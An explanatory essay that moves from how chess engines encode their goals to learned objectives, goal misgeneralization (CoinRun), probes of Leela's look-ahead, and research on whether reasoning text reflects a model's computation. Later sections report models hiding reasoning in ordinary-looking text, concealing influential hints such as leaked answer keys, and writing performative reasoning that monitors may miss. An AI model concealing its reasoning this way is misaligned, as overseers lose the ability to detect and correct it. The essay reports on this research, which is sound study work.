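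Chess players learn to keep the king and rook close together in this endgame so that the king can protect the rook. The table repeatedly separated them because doing so delayed the loss the longest. The two masters wanted to know the strategy behind the defence, but Thompson could only tell them that each move was in the table. ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales* recounts how Friedel challenged other top players, including US champion Walter Browne, to the same test at a tournament in New Jersey in the early 1980s. They told him it would be easy and then failed repeatedly.

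The rule for Nim is as exact as Thompson's table, but it takes only a few sentences to state, so a player can learn it and apply it to a new position. The table contains no such rule. Someone could confirm that a move in the table is best by following best play to checkmate, but would learn nothing that helps with the next position. The program also looked up each position separately and kept no plan from one move to the next, so the separation of king and rook was not part of a plan.

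### Predicting the result but not the moves

Berliner and Day could at least predict that the table would delay defeat as long as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the theory of AI, has built a general argument on this kind of case. The main version is in *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. It is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found he could not write a convincing story about someone much more intelligent than himself.

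Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves, so a weaker player cannot predict them all. That player can still be confident that Deep Blue will win. The stronger the program is, the more confident the player can be about the result, and the less confident about individual moves.

To show that these are separate beliefs, Yudkowsky imagines a second program called RandomBlue. An observer assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make in the current position, and RandomBlue picks its move at random with those probabilities. The observer has the same expectations about each program's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win the game and RandomBlue to play no better than the observer's own guesses.

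The two also differ in what a surprising move means. Suppose the observer gave a certain rook move a 2% chance. If Deep Blue plays it, the observer should now expect a worse result for Deep Blue's opponent, because Deep Blue must have rated this move above the others, including the ones the observer thought best. If RandomBlue plays it, it is probably a bad move picked at random.

The argument's first assumption is that the observer already knows the goal. *Belief in Intelligence*, an earlier essay from Read the Sequences, gives the example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport in a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor cannot predict a single turn but knows where they will end up, because the friend wants to get there and knows the way. A visitor who did not know the destination could predict very little. The Arbital entry suggests inferring a goal from a system's past actions.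 If their consequences can be described compactly, the system may be aiming at those consequences. This method requires a record of past behaviour, whereas a chess engine's goal can be read from its terminal scores before its first game.

The observer also has to be right about the system's competence. If Silver's account of game 1 is correct, Kasparov reasoned as the argument recommends. He saw a strong player make an unlikely move and concluded that it must have seen something he had missed. But in that account Deep Blue had chosen the move at random, so he should have drawn the conclusion that applies to RandomBlue. Fortresses raise a similar problem, since even a very strong engine can misjudge them.

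A reader's comment on a companion entry, Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, correctly objects that anyone could in theory work out Deep Blue's next move by following its program on paper. The entry claims only that a person cannot predict the moves without the aid of a machine. At 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue examined about 36 billion positions in three minutes. A person who examined one a second would need more than a thousand years to find the same move. Another computer running the same code would be much quicker, but it would give the observer the move without the reason for it. The argument for unpredictability fails in very simple games such as noughts and crosses, where a person can learn perfect play and no program can do better.

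Finally, the argument assumes that the engine can act only on the board. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a beginner facing a strong chess program cannot imagine everything it might do on the board, but can be sure it will not knock the board over. He adds that every game takes place in the real world, which is far more complicated. For example, a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a competent person, unless it finds a way onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent.

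For a classical engine, the code gives good grounds for this assumption. The search compares only the legal moves it gets from the move generator, so it cannot choose an option that the generator never lists, however much that option might help the engine win. Apart from bugs, a reader can therefore rule out a class of behaviour without following any of the search. This is also why "it will win" is a satisfying prediction in chess. If the engine can affect only the board, hardly anyone needs to care how it wins. If a system can act in other ways, someone who can predict only that it will succeed does not know what else it might do along the way.

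### Programs that people could follow

Some early researchers wanted programs that reasoned like chess players. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon completed one in 1958. They organised it around named goals, such as material balance, control of the centre and the development of pieces. Each goal had its own routine for proposing moves, so a reader could trace a proposed move back to a purpose that any player would recognise. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Minimax Algorithm and Alpha-Beta Pruning*, the program used rules of thumb from well-known chess strategies to reduce the number of moves it had to explore. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, describes it as the first program written to imitate human grandmasters.

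Strong players think in roughly this way. Hoekenga describes a 1938 study in which the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud. The best players examined no more possibilities than those one level below, but they went straight to the good ones. A later study followed one player for nine years as he rose from weak amateur to leading Canadian master. It found that his knowledge of positions and strategy had grown, but that he analysed no more extensively than at the start.

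Most researchers wanted learning programs to deliver more accurate or more plentiful information, or to deliver it faster or more cheaply. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine intelligence, added in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (1982) that users should be able to understand the information. He called the range of programs that meet this requirement the "human window".

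Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* explains the idea using the endgame of queen against rook. A short program could in principle play it by searching every line to the end, though this would take far too long in practice. People can understand the program because it is little more than the rules of chess, but they could never carry out the search themselves. With Thompson's table, by contrast, a person could look up moves as in a telephone directory without any idea what they were for. The human window lies between the two, where a person can both understand the method and carry it out. It is narrow because human capacities are small. Michie and Johnston estimate that a person can make about 18 elementary mental distinctions a second and hold about seven items in short-term memory.

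A program inside the window might divide the endgame into stages, each with an aim such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. It would identify the current stage from a few features of the position and search only far enough to complete it. The program could give the aim of the stage as the reason for a move.

Van Emden and Vellino argue that such programs could even use the fewest computing resources overall. A full search needs a lot of processing and a full table needs a lot of memory, while a program with stages needs a moderate amount of each. They concede that this matters little for a four-piece endgame, since any computer on sale can already hold the full table.

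In the full game, the readable designs lost because deeper search won more games. A selective program, which examines only the moves its rules consider promising, can discard the best move at any ply. If it keeps the best move in 95% of positions and its errors are independent, it has only about a 66% chance of keeping every move in an eight-ply line of best play. Alpha-beta never discards a move that would have changed the result at the chosen depth, and it needs no chess knowledge to decide what to skip. In the best case, it can search eight plies deep by examining three million positions, while plain minimax would get barely past four with the same number.

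David Slate and Larry Atkin made this change in the 1970s when they wrote Chess 4.0. In a passage quoted in the Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess (Program)*, they say that years of dissatisfaction with their generator of plausible moves led them to replace selective search with full-width search, which examines every legal move. They called this "ostensibly a more primitive algorithm". Faster computers then made such programs stronger without anyone adding more chess knowledge. Thompson's program Belle contained very little of it and, according to Michie and Johnston, could beat 499 out of every 500 players in the world. Knowledge still helped at the top level, and Schaeffer and Plaat thought that Deep Blue's biggest improvement before the rematch was in its evaluation function. But that knowledge was used to score positions at the end of a huge search, which did not make the search easier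 to follow.

Chess tournaments don't reward programs for explaining their moves. Michie and Johnston thought computers used for other purposes should explain themselves, even at some loss of performance. One of Michie's examples, which van Emden and Vellino retell, was a steel mill run by the Dutch company Hoogovens in the 1970s. A computer controlled the speed of the rollers, and operators could override it if they suspected a fault. The operators knew what the system was supposed to achieve but couldn't understand what it was doing. At first they were tempted to override it when it was working well, and after they had learned to leave it alone, they failed to override it when it went wrong.

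## Where the objective goes when evaluation is learned

The engines that outplayed the readable designs still scored positions with a human-written formula. The strongest engines now score them with neural networks, and some programs have also dropped the search. Four designs, each leaving more to training than the last, show where the objective is written down and whether it still has any effect during play.

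### Stockfish

When Stockfish gained its neural evaluation in August 2020, its developers changed only how the engine scores unfinished positions. They kept the alpha-beta search and the terminal scores. The network takes basic facts about the board and returns a number, as the formula did. It is fast enough for a deep search because a typical move alters only part of its calculation. According to Stockfish's announcement, the developers trained it on millions of positions evaluated at a moderate search depth. In a test of 60,000 games, it gained about 93 points over the old evaluation on the Elo rating scale, which means scoring about 63% of the available points.

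The old formula stayed in Stockfish's code until July 2023. *Remove classical evaluation*, the note that accompanied the change, calls it probably the best of its class but says it had become unimportant for the engine's strength. The developers had kept it unchanged through five releases in case it suggested new inputs for the network or improvements to the search, but it never did. It took up about a quarter of the program, and by then the engine used it only in positions that a large material advantage had nearly decided, where its speed outweighed its errors. In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it lowered the engine's rating by 1.7 to 2.4 Elo points, or at most about a third of a percentage point of its score.

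Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without the formula. It included a second, faster network for easily decided positions, which had been the formula's last remaining use. According to the release notes, Stockfish 16.1 gained up to 27 Elo points over the previous version, but that figure covers every change in the release.

The current code still defines wins, draws and losses, and the search still uses their scores. But the trade-offs can no longer be read in the code, because the evaluation has no hand-written term for the queen or for how many extra moves are worth a pawn. A reader can remove a queen from a position and see how far the score falls, but the result applies only to that position.

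### AlphaZero and Leela

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, never had a hand-written evaluation. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of chess and had it play against itself, starting from random weights. Its network takes a position and produces a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of the result, v. When a game ends, the program records the result as z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the weights, θ, to reduce this quantity:

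```
l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²
```

The first part is the squared error in the predicted result. If the network gave 0.2 to a player who went on to win, the error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training shifts the weights to raise the estimate. The second part pulls the move probabilities towards π, the proportions in which the search tried the different moves. The last part keeps the weights small.

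AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search instead of minimax. The search explores many continuations from the current position. At each step it favours moves to which the network assigns a high probability and that have led to good estimates so far, with a bonus for moves it has seldom tried. AlphaZero then usually plays the move the search has tried most often. In a 100-game match against the 2016 version of Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

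AlphaZero's designers wrote the purpose of chess into the program only as the three values of z. During play, the program uses those values directly only when the search reaches a finished game, and it relies on v everywhere else. In one respect v is easier to interpret than Shannon's formula, because its training target makes it a forecast of the result. Shannon's 9 for a queen is also a forecast, but a reader has to work that out from the rest of the program. But v has no separate terms, so nobody can look up which features of a position produced it.

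The forecast also assumes good play by both sides. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) compared AlphaZero's understanding of chess with that of four grandmasters, and lists this as a difference in motivation. A grandmaster may pick a slightly worse move because a particular opponent is likely to answer it badly, but AlphaZero's training gives it no information about particular opponents.

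Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source engine that follows the same method. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that a new transformer design increased Leela's strength by more than 100 Elo points, and that versions using the design beat Stockfish in top computer tournaments.

### A transformer without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, removed the search too. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position, which produced 15.3 billion scored moves. Stockfish's network had learned from an earlier version that used human chess heuristics, so the old formula probably influenced the new data somewhat, though indirectly.

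The researchers then trained transformers to predict Stockfish's scores. The program uses the network to score every legal move and plays the move with the highest score. It never examines the opponent's replies. The table compares the largest model with other programs. Tournament Elo comes from games among the programs, and the puzzles are 10,000 Lichess positions with known solutions.

| Program | Search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
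|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per move | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Leela, value network only | no | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, policy (move) network only | no | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest transformer | no | 2299 | 95.4% |

In fast games on Lichess, the transformer reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap: people tend to resign lost positions while programs play on, programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely, and people and programs rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable.

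Playing on matters because the transformer sometimes fails to finish games it has won. The cause lies in how the researchers prepared the training data. They converted Stockfish's centipawn scores into winning percentages:

```
win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 · centipawns))
```

An advantage of one pawn becomes 59%, and an advantage of nine pawns becomes 96.5%. Every forced checkmate becomes 100%, however long it takes. The researchers then divided the percentages into 128 equal bands, so any advantage above about 13 pawns falls into the same top band as an immediate mate.

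In one game, a smaller version of the model chose a mate in five moves when it could have forced mate in three. The slower mate would do no harm if the model followed through, but it has no record of its earlier moves and may choose a different winning plan on the next turn. Each extra move is another chance for a mistake, which can lead to a draw or even a loss. The researchers therefore added a check. If the network rates its five best moves above 99% and Stockfish confirms this, the program plays whichever of the five Stockfish prefers. The grandmaster rating thus seems to belong to a program that could use a searching engine in won positions.

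Stockfish distinguishes mate in three from mate in five, but the researchers' conversion rule removed that distinction before training began. Anyone who read the rule could have predicted trouble, so omissions in a training objective can sometimes be found by reading it, as they can in Shannon's formula. During play, the program applies a hand-written score to only one kind of finished game, a draw by repetition. If a move would bring about the same position for the third time, the program sets that move's winning percentage to 50%. It has no such score for checkmate, so unless Stockfish steps in, the program gives mate only when the network predicts a higher score for the mating move than for the others.

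### Language models

A language model's training objectives are also written in code, but that code doesn't run when people use the model. In the first stage of training, the penalty for each token is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Ruoss and colleagues used the same kind of objective in chess to train one variant of their model to predict Stockfish's preferred move, without scores. In a small-scale comparison, this variant solved 65.7% of puzzles, while a version that predicted a score for every move solved 83.3%, though much of the difference came from the first variant having less training data.

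That variant is the closest chess counterpart to a language model. It outputs a probability for each move and contains no number that estimates who is winning. Likewise, a finished language model generates text without using the reward from its second stage of training.

The user's request may state an aim in plain words, but the request is input to the program, like the position on a chessboard. Whether the model pursues that aim depends on its weights.

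### The objective in training and the goal afterwards

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) gave an influential account of how a network's objective can differ from the one used to train it. They call the training objective the base objective. Training might produce a network that itself searches through possible actions for those that do well by some internal measure, which they call the mesa-objective. Training can correct this measure only where it leads to worse results on the training examples, so a measure that agrees with the base objective on those examples and differs elsewhere survives. The term applies only to networks that search internally, but a network that does not search can also end up steering towards an outcome nobody intended.

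Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level, jumps over obstacles and avoids enemies. Touching a coin earns a reward and ends the level. The researchers trained an agent on many automatically generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, and it became good at the game.

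They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, but it often ran past the coin to the right-hand end of the level. Getting the coin and going to the right-hand end had earned exactly the same reward in training, so the reward did not favor either goal. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in a small share of the training levels, the failure became much less common.

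The reward code referred only to the coin, so someone who read it would have predicted the agent's behaviour wrongly. Watching the agent play the training levels would not have helped either. The experiment shows that this failure can happen, but not how common it is, because the researchers created the ambiguity deliberately and the game is far simpler than anything a language model does.

*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues from evolution that such mismatches are likely. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but it gave them separate desires for things such as hot meals. Those desires served reproduction well until people became clever enough to invent birth control. Gradient descent may differ from natural selection in ways that weaken the analogy, but CoinRun at least shows that a learned drive can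 be useful throughout training without matching the intended goal.

### Chess concepts inside the networks

The training code does not determine what a network aims for, so researchers have tried to infer its goals from the network's internals. Chess suits this work because people already have names for many of the concepts a network might represent. A common tool is the probe, a small model trained to predict a property of a position, such as king safety, from the network's internal numbers.

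*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) used probes to test for a wide range of human concepts at different stages of training. No one had taught AlphaZero these concepts, yet probes could detect many of them as it learned, with material appearing early and king safety later. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it to choose moves.

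The results are weaker for Ruoss and colleagues' transformer. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) used probes to look for six concepts, including control of the centre and well-placed knights. The probes reached up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50–65% in the deep ones, compared with about 50% for guessing. Accuracy also fell by roughly ten percentage points for many concepts on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations. However, the last layers only have to produce a score for a move, so they may discard information that is no longer useful for that.

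Some of the concepts in these networks may be new to people but still learnable. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero and turned them into puzzles for four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. All four solved more of the puzzles after studying examples. With four players, the study is only a proof of concept.

### Evidence of look-ahead

A network can represent material or king safety without having a plan. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for signs that Leela's network works out future moves without Leela's external search. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so the researchers could examine its internal numbers for one square at a time. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White sacrifices a knight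 on g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook moves to h4 with checkmate.

In the main experiment, the researchers altered a puzzle slightly in a way that changed Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They ran Leela on both versions, then copied the numbers for a single square from the altered run into the original one. If the probability of the right move dropped, that square had held information Leela used to find the move. The square where White's second move would land (h4 in the example) was unusually important. Replacing its numbers in the tenth layer cut the odds of the right move by as much as a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the unrelated squares was much smaller on average.

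The researchers also found a component in the twelfth layer that often carries information from that future square back to the square of the immediate move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers, could lower the probability of the right move from 50% to 18% or less. A probe predicted the square of White's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

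Sceptics reply that Leela may have memorised patterns that span several moves without learning a general procedure for looking ahead. They point to composed chess problems, which look unlike ordinary games. Leela's network often picks the right first move in these, but its success rate does not fall when the mate is longer, and it still gives White a less than even chance of winning. A player who had seen the mate would be certain of winning. The results could also reflect lucky guesses on very hard problems. Jenner and colleagues had tried to exclude such guesses by discarding puzzles that the weaker network could solve. Both sides can accept that Leela relies heavily on pattern recognition. Jenner and colleagues claim look-ahead only for complex tactical positions, and they did not test whether Leela compares different lines of play.

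Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this on 609 puzzles with two promising lines. Disrupting the squares that mattered to one line often made the network switch to the other, as one would expect if it had considered both. Cruz also found traces of moves up to seven plies ahead, though the signal at that distance was faint and the mechanism varied greatly with the type of position. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, replaced Leela's internal modules with simpler approximations that are easier to follow, and also report that it reasons about several possibilities in parallel. None of these experiments identifies a mesa-objective, which would be a measure the network uses to rank the lines it considers.

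### Solutions that the network finds and drops

Even a correct account of the look-ahead can predict the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, fed the internal numbers after each of Leela's 15 layers into the part of the network that outputs moves, to see which move the network would have played if it had stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first, but the final layer replaced it with another. Nearly half of these puzzles led to a forced checkmate.

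The look-ahead was working in these positions. Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests and got similar results, with somewhat smaller effects. The replaced solutions involved a sacrifice 87% of the time, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. To find out what had changed between the layers, the researchers measured each layer's choices with the hand-written evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, which Stockfish's developers discarded in a later version. Later layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

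The researchers then adjusted the network's internal numbers to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on its play. This recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment corrected 519 wrong answers and introduced 129 new errors.

Leela's network learns to match the results of its own search, so Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the puzzles to see what the network would have learned from them. On average, the search put 93% of its visits on the winning move, so the training objective was not the problem. Positions like these had probably never come up in training, and the network's preference for safe moves, which usually helps, carried over to them. In CoinRun, too, a behaviour learned in training persisted where it no longer helped. But Leela's network solves most puzzles, and a bias towards safe moves is hardly a goal in its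 own right.

With enough search, the full engine still finds the winning move, but it takes longer than it would with the move probabilities from the second-to-last layer. On puzzles that the network already solves, however, the last layer makes the search more efficient.

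## Whether reasoning text reflects the computation

Researchers had to use the numbers in Leela's layers to work out how it chose a move. A reasoning model writes out pages of working, and if the text matched what its layers did, an observer could read how the model reached its answer. Many researchers treat the text this way. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) examined 1,000 recent papers that used reasoning text in designing a model or a dataset, and estimated that 244 of them also treated the text as a way to interpret the model. Among the papers on medicine, 16 of 42 did.

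### Visible, faithful and monitorable

Li and colleagues split this view into claims that need separate evidence. Visibility means that an observer has access to some record of the reasoning, faithfulness means that the text reflects the computation, and monitorability means that an observer can detect a behaviour from the text. A coherent page of working establishes only visibility. They also treat monitorability as relative to a particular kind of monitor, such as another language model, and require that monitor to beat the baseline on cases that weren't used to set it up.

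Researchers ran two studies to show that evidence for one property does not establish another. In a study of computer security, the reasoning model DeepSeek-14B analysed code for flaws. The researchers found a pattern in the model's internal numbers that accompanied statements that it had identified a flaw, and they held that pattern constant while the model worked. The model changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they held random patterns constant. The statement disappeared in 13 of the 27 cases that had contained one. The pattern therefore seems to have influenced both the text and the verdict somewhat, though the verdict result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

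A jury of three language models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jurors saw the code, the reasoning text, the final answer and a reference answer. They were right 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. In one case, DeepSeek-14B claimed that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program write past the end of its memory. This cannot happen, because the functions all stop at the same null character. All three jurors accepted the claim, but a human expert with the same material rejected it.

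The other study added a misleading hint to multiple-choice questions, a line stating that an expert endorsed a particular wrong option. On 48 questions, DeepSeek-14B answered correctly without the hint but switched to the expert's option with it. A monitor correctly sorted a test set of 22 changed and unchanged answers, but a rule that looked only at the final answer would have done equally well, so the reasoning text may have added nothing. Most of the texts (73%) mentioned the expert, but seven attempts to locate the hint's influence inside the network failed, so nobody could check whether the texts described its role correctly.

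Neither study clearly shows one property without the other. There is little evidence that the text in the security study was faithful, and judging a technical argument is harder than noticing that a model intends to cheat. In the study of hints, the text may have been faithful. The results do support the conclusion that a monitor's success or failure does not measure faithfulness.

### Working and justification

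Whether the text is faithful depends partly on what the model uses it for. Li and colleagues credit Emmons and colleagues with distinguishing reasoning text as computation from reasoning text as rationalization. If a model multiplies two long numbers and writes down the partial products, the text is part of the computation, because later tokens depend on those products and the answer would probably be wrong without them. If someone asks the same model which country Paris is in, it can produce the answer in a single pass through its layers. Any reasoning it writes first more likely justifies an answer it has already reached.

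A justification can be sensible and still describe the wrong process. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

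The model had presumably learned that explanation from people's descriptions of addition, and separately learned to add, because training rewarded right answers whatever the method. Other models don't use the schoolbook method either. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* examined three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers as points on a helix and manipulate those points to add them. Haiku gave its explanation after it had finished the sum, so the example shows that a model's account of what its layers did can be wrong, but not that the working it writes for a harder problem is wrong too.

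A model may have to write out its working on harder problems, because its layers can carry out only a limited number of steps before each token. If so, the text is most informative in the most important cases, such as elaborate deception, which would take many steps to plan.

The argument implies that the text must carry information, but not that a person could read it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes work in which Roger and Greenblatt demonstrated that models can hide reasoning steps in ordinary-looking text. The threshold also depends on the model, since a larger model may solve in its layers what a smaller one has to write out, and designs with recurrent depth allow more steps between words. Finally, a long task can include a short decision. A model might need a thousand words to write a program but decide to take a shortcut in a single run through its layers, and the argument gives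 no reason to expect that decision to appear in the text.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Most experiments on faithfulness have tested short decisions of this kind. Turpin and colleagues began this line of work in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that these changed the models' answers without appearing in their explanations. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an online essay, explains that if similar cases differ in one feature, and that feature changes the answer but none of the explanations mention it, then some of its influence must bypass the written reasoning.

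Young reports that Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, then checked whether the model's answer changed. The answer depended on the reasoning text much more in some tasks than in others.

Those studies predate today's reasoning models, which mention such influences more often. *Inference time compute more faithful a research note* compared two reasoning models with six ordinary ones. The reasoning models mentioned the cues that had swayed them much more reliably than the ordinary models, whose rates of doing so were often close to 0%.

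In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic inserted six types of hint into multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in only 39%. The reasoning texts that omitted the hint were longer, on average, than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions. Further reinforcement learning on outcomes improved the rates modestly and then stopped helping.

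Young repeated the experiment in 2026 on 12 models with published weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that option, which happened 10,276 times with the five hints that consisted of added text. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning text in each of these cases acknowledged relying on the hint. It judged that 69.7% did overall, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used per token explained almost none of this variation.

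Young also ran a second classifier, which first searched for telltale words and passed the remaining cases to a panel of three language models.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
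| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The model itself chose this answer earlier | 35.5% | 68.6% |

The professor's row shows how much the results depend on the definition of faithfulness. The word search counted a text as faithful if it mentioned the professor at all, while Sonnet 4 had instructions to check whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A text that mentions the professor but argues for the same answer on other grounds could pass the word search and fail Sonnet 4's check. The choice of classifier also changes which model ranks first. Qwen3.5-27B is first of the 12 by word search and panel, with 98.9%, but seventh according to Sonnet 4, with 68.3%. Young (2026) concludes in a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, that faithfulness is not an objective property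 of a model that a single percentage can capture.

This also makes it hard to compare studies. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8% of cases in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Acknowledgement may also depend on the kind of hint. In work by Cornish and Rogers that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time, but helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

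A user who sees only a model's final answer would usually not find out about the hint. By a rough keyword count, the models in Young's study mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its answers. Young describes this as suppression, although a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

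Critics of these experiments think they test the wrong thing. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a text can leave out a hint without being unfaithful, because a step-by-step narrative shouldn't be expected to include everything in a network's computation. A contributor to the LessWrong thread *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* adds that using such a hint takes almost no reasoning, so the results provide little evidence about plans that a model could only work out in writing. Both points limit what the percentages show. But if a model's answer depended on a professor's opinion and its text gives only historical arguments, the reader still gets the wrong reason for the answer.

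### Reasoning after the answer is settled

Hints test whether the text leaves out a cause. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked when the model arrives at its answer and whether the text shows this at the time. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science problems.

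The researchers tried to predict the model's final answer at many points in each reasoning text, using three methods. They trained a probe to read the answer from the model's internal numbers. They interrupted the model and made it answer immediately. They gave the text so far to another language model, called a monitor, which reported the answer the text had indicated, if any.

On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, but the monitor caught up much later. On the science problems, all three began near chance and improved together. The researchers compared how quickly the probe and the monitor improved over the course of the text. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science problems, where 0 means they improved at the same rate. For GPT-OSS-120B, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so its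 text lagged somewhat behind the probe even on the hard science problems.

One question was about what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe gave option B a probability above 90% before DeepSeek-R1 had written a word. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative. On a question about the programming language Python, the probe at first favoured the answer for version 2. At step 38 the model wrote that the question was about version 3, and both the text and the probe switched to a different answer.

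Such moments seem mostly genuine. The researchers found that the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation in 2% of steps in texts where the probe was above 90% confident throughout, compared with 4.5% in the others. But the text changed after the internal numbers did in some settings and before them in others.

"Performative" may be too strong a word for some of this reasoning. A person who is fairly sure of an answer may still check the other options, and the probe shows only that the answer is present in the network, not that the model has stopped considering alternatives. But the checking rarely changed anything. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident, it kept 97% of its accuracy on the recall questions and used 68% fewer tokens.

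The results support the claim that models use their reasoning text to work out the answer when a task is hard, and they also show that difficulty depends on the model. On the recall questions, smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 needed more of their text to reach an answer. A more capable model may therefore write text that reveals less about its computation on the same task, because it needs the text less.

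### Useful text that is not a valid argument

Even when a model needs its text, the text may not be a correct derivation of the answer. This is difficult to test in ordinary language, so *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial school mathematics problems whose solutions a program can check step by step. A typical problem gives the number of manatees in each salt marsh and the number of certain organs in each manatee, sometimes defining one number in terms of another, and asks for the total number of organs in a marsh. The program checks the arithmetic and whether each step uses the right quantities.

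The researchers trained small language models from scratch on problems that needed up to 15 operations, each paired with a correct, complete solution, and then tested the models on longer problems. At 15 operations, 0.5% of the correct answers came with an invalid solution. The share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23. About half of the invalid solutions at 23 operations had no errors in form or arithmetic. A reader could find the mistake in these, usually a step that used the wrong quantity, only by comparing the solution with the problem.

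The researchers trained some models on deliberately damaged solutions. In one version, they scrambled the opening sentences, about a fifth of the text, into an unreadable block. The model learned to produce scrambled openings too. None of its solutions passed the checker, yet it answered 60.1% of the 23-operation problems correctly, compared with 58.0% for the model trained on clean solutions and 17.7% for one trained to answer without any working. The scrambled text clearly helped, so a model can depend on its text even where a person cannot follow it.

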